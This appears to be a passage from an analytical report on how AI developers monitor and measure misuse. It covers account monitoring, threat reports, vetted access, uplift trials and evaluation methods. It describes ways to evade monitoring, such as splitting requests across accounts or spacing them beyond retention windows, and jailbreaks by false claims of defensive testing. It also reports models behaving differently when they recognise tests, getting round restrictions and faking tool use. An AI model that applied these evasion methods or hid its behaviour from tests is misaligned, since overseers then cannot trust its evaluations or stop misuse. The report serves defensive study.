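Microsoft's classifiers assign each harmful prompt or answer a category and a severity. A second system scores the customer's overall pattern of use, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, make a high score more likely.

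Microsoft usually has a language model review flagged material first, and its staff step in if the model's confidence is too low. OpenAI has trained staff assess flagged ChatGPT conversations. They read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for further review. Human review is slower and more intrusive than automated review, but people can recognise when a novelist or penetration tester keeps triggering the classifiers with legitimate work. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

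Microsoft and Anthropic restrict what reviewers can see. A Microsoft reviewer needs a manager's approval for each period of access, works from a secured computer and looks up individual requests by number. Anthropic lets a small group of approved reviewers read business customers' conversations, for example after an automated flag, and records every access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

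Penalties depend on the product. ChatGPT users whose requests break the rules will usually get a warning or no answer, and OpenAI says it bans users for egregious behaviour in very limited circumstances. But if a user is planning violence, it aims to close all of the user's accounts, starting immediately with the one involved, and stop the person from opening new ones. Banned users can appeal.

Microsoft emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. It can suspend customers who do neither, or whose abuse is severe or keeps recurring. Contacting the customer first makes sense because an Azure customer is often a business with thousands of users, and closing its account would cut off all of them for what one person did.

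Someone banned by one company can still sign up with a competitor. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats. Public threat reports also help, because they describe the operators' websites and methods as well as their use of AI.

### Evidence that builds up over many requests

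A live classifier can use only the content it is given at the time. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. For example, someone might ask for three things that system administrators also ask for: a list of a company's public servers on Monday, a script that tests many logins on Wednesday, and a tool for compressing and uploading large folders on Friday.

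Keeping the record helps because evidence accumulates across requests. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and a certain kind of request is three times as common among attackers as among honest users. If the requests are independent, each one triples the odds that the user is an attacker, so after n requests the odds are 3^n to 9,999.

| Requests seen together | Chance that the user is an attacker |
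|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 86% |

Ten suspicious requests from one person justify an investigation even if none of them would justify a block on its own. But an estimate that counts each request as separate evidence of misuse will be overconfident, because one person's requests, like repeated classifier alarms, are rarely independent. The person's job may explain all ten, so reviewers need to find out what it is before they treat the tenth request as proof.

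The table also shows how to avoid detection. An attacker who sends the ten requests from ten accounts keeps the suspicion on each account at only 0.03%, unless the company can link the accounts, for example through a shared payment card. Spacing the requests two weeks apart also works, because a 30-day record then never holds more than three of them, unless an earlier flag led the company to keep the data longer.

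Repeated attempts at a jailbreak are easier to catch. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. The failed attempts barely slow an automated attacker, but they stand out in stored records, so monitoring can partly compensate for a classifier that a patient attacker would eventually beat.

### Campaigns that developers have reported

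In November 2025, Anthropic reported a hacking campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It divided the attacks into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated the AI had done 80–90% of the work.

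Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign in mid-September, after the live safeguards had missed it. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then, a small number of the break-ins had succeeded.

A later campaign depended less on a person directing each step. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites Anthropic's September 2026 threat report on the operation, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A check on any one agent would reveal only that agent's part of the attack.

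Influence campaigns are harder still to catch from the text alone, since a political post can be acceptable if its author is honest about who they are. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel. Investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and found a website of copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The operators had tried to hide that they were in Russia. The campaign apparently reached only small audiences, so the ban probably prevented little immediate harm, but it exposed an elaborate operation early.

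### The account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Detecting a dangerous user is only useful if the company then responds appropriately. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user who had been discussing gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were her mother and stepbrother, and an educational assistant and five children at her former school.

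O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. OpenAI's reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required before referring someone to the police. O'Leary also wrote that the shooter had used a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public.

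The letter described a looser standard for referrals. A case can now qualify even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. OpenAI said that under these rules it would have referred the June 2025 account. It had made the change "several months ago", but didn't answer when Global News asked for the date. The date matters because the company could have rechecked its recent bans as soon as it adopted the new standard. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon later requested a similar review. He wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the national police.

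Lawsuits dispute OpenAI's account of how it reached the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims that the company's global affairs team rejected recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia's suit, filed on 21 September, alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). If the allegations are true, new criteria alone won't fix the problem, because who makes the final decision also matters. In either version, the software and the reviewers had detected the first account eight months before the attack.

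A lower threshold for referral would also send police to more people who pose no threat. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and five of those users would go on to attack someone. A rule that refers 2% of the others would send police to about 200 people who would not have attacked anyone. Some might be in distress, and an unexpected visit could make it worse. Al-Sibai reported that users objected in 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that it might report an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Six months later, the company was criticized for reporting too little.

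Canadian critics want clearer rules. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that it would be better for companies to be open about how they handle these cases than to report more of them to the police. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic, points out that restricting who may use chatbots wouldn't settle what a company must do once it detects alarming behaviour. Both points are persuasive, because a company that sets its own threshold in private can change it after every scandal, and outsiders can't tell whether the change was an improvement.

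The only figure OpenAI has released since then is more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, or about two a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown. It also gave no baseline (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026), so the figure doesn't show whether the looser standard increased referrals. OpenAI plans to start publishing regular reports in early 2027.

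In the same announcement, OpenAI said ChatGPT will be more cautious with information a user could misuse if their recent chats contain warning signs of violence. This gives OpenAI an option short of closing the account, and a false alarm harms the user much less than a mistaken ban or police visit would.

### What the totals leave out

OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of abusive accounts by October 2025, a figure that Dataconomy also gives. One network can include many accounts, so this figure, like the referral figure, is not a count of banned accounts. Even a complete count of bans would be a poor measure of total abuse, because it would include only the abuse that the company found.

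If a company bans 1,000 abusive accounts, it may have caught 80% of 1,250 or 10% of 10,000. A rise in bans could mean more abuse, better detection or a stricter rule. The total may also include innocent users, and one person may account for dozens of bans. Threat reports are also biased because companies choose which cases to publish, and a campaign the company stopped reflects better on it than one it learned about from the victims.

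A developer could estimate its detection rate by planting test accounts. Red teamers would use them to carry out split-up projects against harmless targets over several weeks, without telling the reviewers which accounts were theirs. If monitoring caught 16 of 20, the estimate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 94%. The developer should also report how long each detection took and how far the project had got, because a table of bans also counts attackers who were caught too late to stop them stealing the victim's data.

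Monitoring can also be checked against cases that outsiders discover. If police or security firms identify 50 abusive accounts and the developer had already flagged 30 of them, its monitoring probably catches around 60% of that kind of abuse. The estimate would be biased if outsiders tend to find the most careless attackers, but it would still be more informative than a total.

### Customers whose data the company can't keep

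Many businesses can't let an AI company keep their conversations. Banks hold non-public information about other firms, lawyers hold privileged documents, and drug companies hold safety reports about patients. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that a business may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts before another company can store their data.

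Providers have long exempted some customers from monitoring, which weakens it. For customers with the older form of zero data retention, the provider checks each request separately and then discards it. An attack on a company's servers that is split into harmless-looking requests over several days would therefore look harmless throughout. Exempt customers still face some checks. Microsoft can run automated reviews as requests arrive, and may ask a customer to accept human review if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, whatever the customer's settings.

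Anthropic tried to close the gap in June by requiring 30-day data storage for everyone who used its new models. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses in regulated industries objected and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Thirty-day storage is still the default, so the headline overstates the change. Eligible customers can use Fable without it for their own internal applications until they move to a new system.

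The new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's software, or the cloud provider's, searches a rolling window of these conversations for attempts at cyberattacks or biological weapons work, and for stolen credentials. If it finds something, it creates a report for the customer's security team, without including any prompts or answers. Pogorelec says no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

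OpenAI previewed a similar system in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that automated checks will look for patterns across interactions while the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys. The customer will get any alert in full, but OpenAI will get only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

These designs address most of the privacy objection from businesses, because a business's own staff can investigate a flag without showing a client's secrets to an outsider. But even if none of the provider's employees can read the text, the monitoring program has to decrypt it to analyse it, so customers still have to trust that program and the people who can change it.

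The more serious weakness is that reports sent to a company's security team don't help if the company itself is running the attack, because the warning goes to the people it is about. They do help against a stolen password, a rogue employee or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's design works better when the customer is the attacker, because OpenAI at least learns that something serious has happened. To investigate severe risks, OpenAI can also withdraw an exemption and have staff read flagged conversations, but it promises to tell the customer in writing first. Honest customers would value that notice, but an attacker could use it to move elsewhere.

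The Next Web notes that OpenAI's system doesn't protect users on its consumer plans, where zero data retention was never available. These users are the most likely to confide something personal to a chatbot, and few of them can negotiate a contract. The companies reply that software does most of the reading and that reviewers see only flagged conversations. That limits how many conversations people read, but it doesn't help someone whose innocent short story triggers a flag.

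### Where monitoring can't reach

An attacker can use a monitored service for the few steps that need a stronger model and a downloaded model for the steps that would reveal their purpose. Even a perfect monitor could then check only fragments of the project.

Resold access also makes account histories unreliable. A reseller may put dozens of strangers on one account or move one customer between many, so the history that reviewers see doesn't belong to a single person. If the reseller's account is banned, the attacker can buy access from someone else. Stolen access is worse because the account's history begins with months of legitimate work. Anthropic says it has seen criminals take over business customers' credentials, and that it could hardly detect this without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

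Monitoring can also be too slow. If a model writes a working exploit in ten minutes and a reviewer reads the flag the next morning, a ban only prevents later attacks. Monitoring works best against slow projects, such as a long espionage campaign or months of laboratory work on a pathogen. When a single answer is enough to cause harm, the developer has to rely on blocking it.

### Vetted access

With monitoring, developers can also block less. A developer can check a penetration tester's identity and employer, which a classifier can't do, then switch off the relevant blocks and watch how the tester uses the model.

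In the earlier calculation, where one user in 10,000 was an attacker, ten suspicious requests from an unknown user meant an 86% chance of an attack. If vetting reduces that share to one in a million, the same ten requests mean a 5.6% chance. It is therefore reasonable to stop the unknown user and let the vetted one continue. This also makes stolen accounts dangerous, because a thief who logs in as a vetted customer would be treated with the same leniency.

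Anthropic's approvals cover one field at a time. Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. For biology, Anthropic planned to enrol a small number of researchers and remove the biology and chemistry blocks but keep the cyber ones. A vaccine researcher doesn't need exploits, and keeping those blocks limits what someone could do with a stolen account. By September, vetted partners in both cybersecurity and the life sciences had access to Mythos 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The temporary exemption from data storage covers only the Fable models, so Mythos customers, who have the fewest blocks, remain under the 30-day rule.

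OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. Researchers who need the most permissive models must apply for a smaller, invitation-only group. Verified users must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid attacking systems without permission.

One objection to these programmes is that they favour people who are already well connected. A large American bank has a security department, lawyers and an account manager at the AI company, while an independent researcher, or the hospital engineer with the abandoned infusion pumps, may have only a personal email address and a good reason for wanting access. Defenders outside the United States may also wait longer, as they did in June, when the US government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations first. Criminals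 can download an open model without applying for access.

Anthropic replies that it has to start with a small group and expand. That is reasonable for the first months of a dangerous new model. Widely used software also protects everyone who runs it, so giving its maintainers early access helps people who never get into the programme. But the case weakens with time, especially if small organisations are still waiting after the developer has learned how vetted customers use the model. OpenAI's identity check for individuals answers the complaint better because it doesn't require an employer, although a passport can't show whether someone has permission to test a particular hospital's pumps.

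Developers could show whether access is fair by publishing how many people apply, how many they approve and how long decisions take, by country and size of organisation. Waiting time is particularly important in security, as an approval two weeks later would have been useless to Hugging Face in July. Organisations that may need unrestricted help in an emergency should apply in advance.

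## What test results say about behaviour in real use

Mythos 5.1's 245 Firefox exploits, a bounty programme's finding of no universal jailbreak and a company's total of banned accounts are real results, but they are not estimates of harm. To estimate harm, an analyst has to work out how many people will try to misuse the model, how many of them will get past the safeguards and how much the model will help those who do. The analyst then has to combine these figures, which is easy to get wrong.

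### From an unguarded result to expected harm

The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers:

extra successes = N × g × u × Δ

N is the number of people who attempt a certain kind of harm, g is the share of them who get past the model's training and classifiers, and u is the share of that second group whom monitoring doesn't stop in time. Δ is uplift, the amount by which the model raises a person's chance of success above what it would be with the tools they already have. The expected harm is the product of these four terms and the average harm per success.

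If 1,000 people try to carry out some attack in a year, and an unguarded model raises their average chance of success by 0.4 percentage points, the model adds 4 successes. If only 5% get past the classifiers, 50 people remain. If the developer bans half of those in time, 25 remain, and the model adds 25 × 0.004 = 0.1 successes. The safeguards appear to have removed 97.5% of the harm.

This calculation assumes that the 50 people who got past the classifiers are typical of the 1,000. They could instead be the most skilled, and the model might raise their chance of success by 4 percentage points. In that case, it would add 25 × 0.04 = 1.0 successes among the 25 who escape a ban, ten times the first estimate. Separate tests of each layer would give the same results in both cases: the model without safeguards adds 4 successes (2 among the 50 skilled people and 2 among the other 950), 5% of people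 get past the classifiers, and the developer bans half of them.

Skilled people may also be better at avoiding bans. If monitoring stops only 5 of the 50, the model adds 1.8 successes. The estimate can also be too high. If the 50 write good prompts but already know the subject so well that the model adds only 0.1 percentage points, the total falls to 0.025 successes.

Multiplying the average success rates for each layer is valid only if getting past one layer is unrelated to a person's chances at the next and to how much they gain from the model. It is safer to estimate the whole sequence separately for each group, such as beginners and experts, and add the results. Having the same testers face every layer also helps, because the people who get past the classifiers are then the ones who test the monitoring.

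Attackers can also share a method. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone publishes a jailbreak that works for everybody all year. In a year when that happens, all 1,000 people get past the classifiers, and the model adds 2 successes even if monitoring stops half of them. The average over all years is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29, almost three times the original estimate of 0.1, although that estimate is right nine years out of ten.

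| Term | Where the evidence comes from | How well it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Threat reports, bans, police cases | Poorly, since these include only the attempts that someone found |
| Share who get past the safeguards | Red teaming, bounties, automated attacks | Fairly well for hired attackers, poorly for real ones |
| Share whom monitoring misses | Planted accounts, cases that outsiders discover | Very poorly |
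| Added chance of success | Trials that compare people with and without the model | A few trials, with wide margins of error |
| Harm per success | Past attacks, expert judgement | Poorly for catastrophes, which are rare |

A capability test on a helpful-only model helps estimate only one of these terms, the added chance of success, and only indirectly. The test measures what the model can do, but the added chance of success depends on the difference the model makes to a person who could also use a search engine, a textbook or another model. In the dispute that led to Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic essentially argued that this difference was zero.

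### A safety case based on time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published attempt to connect these terms. It describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from one kind of misuse below a set limit. The attackers in the example are novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks on an attempt.

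Developers can measure safeguards by how much they delay an attacker. Experts write a set of requests that someone planning an attack would need to make. Red teamers try to get useful answers to these requests from the model with its safeguards on, and the developer records how many they have obtained after each hour of work. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as a helpful-only model's answer.

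The developer doesn't ban the red teamers' accounts, because that would interrupt the test. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds to their record the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures. This method treats monitoring as another delay, which is reasonable for someone who can sign up again but less reasonable for someone the police arrest.

Next, the developer calculates how the delay affects an attacker's chances. Let Q be the number of harmful requests a person makes per day with an unguarded model, and E(r) the number of days it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. A person with the guarded model needs r/Q + E(r) days to get as far as someone with the unguarded model gets in r/Q days.

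For example, a person who makes 10 requests a day needs 8 days to get 80 answers from an unguarded model. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 12 days, the same 80 answers take 20 days with the guarded model. If the chance of success after 20 days is 0.5% with no AI, 4% with the unguarded model and 1% with the guarded one, the safeguards cut the uplift from 3.5 percentage points to 0.5 for anyone who gives up after 20 days.

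People differ in how long they persist, so the developer averages the chance of success over the range of times that experts expect. It multiplies this by the number of attempts a year and the damage per success, does the same calculation for a world without the model, and subtracts. (Anyone using the paper's formulas should note that the one for a world without the model contains the success curve for the unguarded model, apparently by mistake.)

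Unlike a pass rate, this approach accounts for how long attackers keep trying. A safeguard that everyone can beat in a month may still prevent most harm if most attackers give up within a week. But the approach gives everyone the same success curve, so it can't represent cases where the people best at evading safeguards also gain the most from the answers. It also assumes that attempts are independent and that their number is fixed. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. In the example of the 1,000 attackers, that would mean using the skilled group's 4 points for everyone.

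A separate simulation covers a shared jailbreak, where all the safeguards fail at once. With the example values, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, because each attacker still needs time to carry out the project. A developer that promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. But the three-month figure depends entirely on the values chosen, and according to the paper, the method is hard to apply when an attacker needs only a few answers. It therefore suits biology better than cybersecurity, where one session can produce a working exploit.

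Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters but think it is generally better than having no model. That seems right as long as nobody takes the final figure too seriously. The model multiplies its other terms by the number of attempts, so if experts guess 10 a year and the truth is 100, the risk is ten times the estimate, however carefully the developer tested its safeguards. The model also covers only novices, who have far less money and skill than a state-backed hacking group like the one Anthropic reported in 2025.

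### A trial of uplift in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they learned their group.

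Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was modified to make cells glow green. The researchers gave safety training and set the goals but provided no instructions, so participants had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

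The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, but they were the companies' ordinary commercial models, so their refusal training was presumably still in place. For the internet group, the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results.

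| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among the 128 regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did no better than the internet group on the main measure, completing all three core tasks. Its success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner, but the difference in success rate was statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked within the tasks. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4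 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models gave beginners a modest benefit without substantially raising the number who finished. The transcripts suggest this was partly because the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task, errors that a beginner may not notice. Their step-by-step instructions for growing cells were usable. Forty per cent of the AI group also never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching.

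The trial was too small to show whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but hardly anyone in either group finished. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's, with a rough 95% interval from 9 points lower to 6 points higher. Both values in the invented example, 0.4 and 4 points, fall inside that interval. Detecting a rise of 0.4 points from 6.6% would take about 62,000 people in each group, so no laboratory trial is likely to measure an uplift that small, even though it could matter a great deal if many people tried.

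The result is mildly reassuring about the public products of mid-2025. With classifiers switched on, those products would presumably have given the same beginners no more help than they got in the trial. A public product in late 2026 may not be as safe, because the models are more than a year newer and people have had more practice with them. The trial is also weak evidence of what experts could do, or what a helpful-only model would add. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, though they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

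Beginners gained much more from AI in a study of computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared people with and without language models on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed this comparison. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them. Together, the two studies suggest that AI is already very good at supplying answers to beginners, and that hands-on skill was the main remaining obstacle in 2025.

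Zhang also found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. This figure is relevant to how many people get past the safeguards, and it is worryingly high for people with no special skill at jailbreaking. But developers deliberately allow a good deal of dual-use information, so the finding doesn't show that the same share would have got help with a weapon.

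People's opinions of how much a model helped them are weaker evidence than either study. During the laboratory trial, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it had. In the crop-disease exercise with Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants told Anthropic that they couldn't have done the task without the model. They may have been right, but every team had the model, so there was no comparison group.

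### How product settings change a result

Testers would have to repeat even a perfect measurement of uplift for each product, because the same weights can behave very differently in different settings. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time through the plain interface and 99.53% of the time on claude.ai, so the share of requests that got some harmful help fell more than elevenfold. Anthropic's other models improved by different amounts.

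| Model | Harmful help, plain interface | Harmful help, claude.ai | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 11 times |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 7 times |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 4 times |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 2.5 times |

The reduction varies too much for an analyst to predict results on the website by applying a standard correction to results from the plain interface. Neither column describes a product that a company builds on the API with its own system prompt. The figures also don't measure the rate of harm in real use, because Anthropic wrote or chose the requests to be harmful, spread them over 16 areas of its usage policy and seven languages, and graded the answers strictly.

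In cybersecurity, the model that answers can depend on whether the classifiers flag the request. Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests in place of Fable 5.1, and the near-tie between the two models applies only to those requests. Fable 5.1 answers the rest, including permitted searches for flaws in source code and the harmless-looking fragments that Trajectory Labs' testers collected. A hostile user who knows how to avoid being flagged could therefore get more help than Opus 4.8's score suggests.

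Fallback also affects tests of behaviour. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, one model puts another through simulated situations, such as a user asking for help with fraud or a task that gives the model a reason to exceed its permissions, and a third model scores the second one's behaviour. To test the complete products, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with all its classifiers and fallbacks, and Mythos 5.1 with no fallback and every classifier except the cyber ones. A classifier could therefore stop a Mythos 5.1 conversation but couldn't switch it to another model.

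Fallback slightly worsened Fable 5.1's results. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 gave slightly more help with forbidden cyberattacks, which it attributes to the missing cyber classifiers. All these scores were low, and scores this low mostly reflect whether a model will help a little, not how dangerous the help is. A weaker model that gives slightly more help with an attack can score worse than a stronger one and still be less dangerous.

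The product is closer to real use than the bare model, but it also got a smaller and less realistic audit. Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations of the model without these safeguards, many of them on real computers inside a sandbox. The comparison of products used about 720, all of them conversations in which the investigating model made up any tool results.

When outsiders publish a bad result, a developer may blame the configuration they tested, but that explanation can be checked. Suppose testers use a chatbot's developer interface to ask how to vote, and 20% of the answers are wrong or outdated.

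The developer replies that some safeguards may have been inactive on that interface. The objection would be reasonable if most voters used the website or the app. The testers can settle it by asking both interfaces the same questions on the same day and publishing both error rates. If 19% of the website's answers are also wrong, the interface explains little of the error rate.

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic tested two earlier models on more than 600 prompts about the elections. Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. The company took this to show that users would consistently get up-to-date information. However, the search rate doesn't measure how often the answers are right, because a model can search the web and still find an old page or misread a new one.

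### Tendencies and the recognition of tests

A model's abilities usually carry over between versions better than its tendencies do. The release model may not share a helpful-only model's flaws or its good behaviour, so testers have to measure tendencies on the release model itself.

Even then, a simulated test covers only the situations its designers thought of. Anthropic lists several weaknesses of its audit, including limited coverage of very long tasks, many agents working together, and tasks that are impossible without leaving the sandbox. OpenAI's agents faced all three conditions before they attacked Hugging Face. Most of the audit's investigations were also in English, so it may underestimate faults that appear more readily in other languages.

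Any test of this size can easily miss rare behaviour. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 got round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the completions it monitored from its own staff's use. A fault that occurred once in 10,000 times would have a 66% chance of never appearing in an audit of 4,100 investigations, if each investigation gave it one chance to appear. The same fault would occur about 1,000 times a day in a service that produces ten million completions a day. An audit designed to provoke bad behaviour should be more likely to find it, but its scores then can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

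Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, 55 harmful prompts 500 times each and used another model to check whether Qwen's reasoning mentioned a test. Qwen refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned that the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned that the user was testing its safety.

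Part of that difference comes from the prompts, because the most blatant ones may cause both suspicion and refusal. When the researchers gave every prompt equal weight, the gap between no mention of a test and a safety test shrank from 45 points to 35. They then intervened directly, by inserting a sentence about being tested into reasoning that had not mentioned it. In 10 of 11 cases, the sentence shifted the refusal rate in the direction they had predicted. A sentence about testing the model's ability to refuse and one about testing its ability to follow complex instructions gave rates 21.9 points apart. (The paper is inconsistent about which kind of sentence increased compliance, but its discussion says that the sentences about safety led to more refusals.)

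Across all 55 prompts, the model refused 44.7% of the time. If real users' requests never made it suspect a test, and nothing else changed, this figure would overstate its refusal rate in use by ten points. But Zhuang and Aranguri picked prompts that made the model mention tests unusually often, and they ran the main analysis on only one model, so others can't apply the ten points as a correction. A better precaution is to report refusal rates separately for responses that mention a test and responses that don't, although this still misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so.

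### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make a test resemble real use by building it from real conversations. OpenAI tried this before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and removed information that identified the users. It deleted the last answer in each conversation, had the new model write a replacement, and used automatic labelling to find answers that broke the company's rules.

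The resulting rates are far lower than those from deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's answers would comply with its policy on harassment, so about one in 2,100 would break it. In 100 million answers, that would be about 47,000 violations. The estimate covers the model alone, and OpenAI expects fewer violations in the real product because other safeguards would stop some of them.

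Replayed prompts occur in roughly the proportions in which people send them, and they contain no artificial scenario for the model to recognise. OpenAI also used replay to look for deceptive behaviour that testers may not think to provoke, such as pretending to have used a tool.

OpenAI acknowledges that replay is limited because traffic changes over time and the files, tools and other surroundings of the original conversation are hard to recreate. In earlier research, OpenAI could predict whether a fault would become much more common with a new model, so it uses replay mainly as a warning of large changes for the worse.

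Replay also leaves everything before the last answer unchanged. The earlier answers came from the old model, and a user might have responded differently to the new model's answers. People also ask more of a better model, so the requests that matter most may not appear in last month's traffic. Rare and serious misuse will hardly appear. If one conversation in ten million involves planning an attack, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of including one.

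A developer could extend the method by sending the replayed conversations through the whole product, with its classifiers and fallback model switched on. This would show how many of the bad answers reach users and how many harmless conversations the safeguards interrupt. It couldn't show how an attacker would react to a block, which the developer can learn only by testing with live attackers. Even then, as Bowen and colleagues point out, nobody can find every possible jailbreak, so tests with safeguards on give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do.

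The likely error therefore depends on which version a tester used and whose behaviour the result is supposed to predict.

| Version tested | What a reader may infer | What a reader may not infer | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Roughly what a thief or a fully successful jailbreaker could obtain | How often users get harmful help, or how the release model tends to behave | Overstates harm from ordinary use, but understates the worst case if the testers missed some of its ability |
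| Release model, no system prompt or classifiers | How well harmlessness training works on the requests in the test | What users of a particular product get, or the most the model can do | Overstates harmful help from the product, and understates ability wherever the model refuses |
| Release model with the product's system prompt | How the model behaves in that product when the classifiers miss a request | How it behaves under another company's prompt | Overstates harmful help to ordinary users, unless the model behaved better because it recognised the test |
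| Release model on replayed conversations | How common frequent faults will be in ordinary use | How often rare attacks or new kinds of misuse will occur | Overstates the bad answers that reach users, and understates rare misuse |
| Deployed system, direct requests | What an ordinary user gets on the date of the test | What a persistent attacker gets | Understates harm from hostile users |
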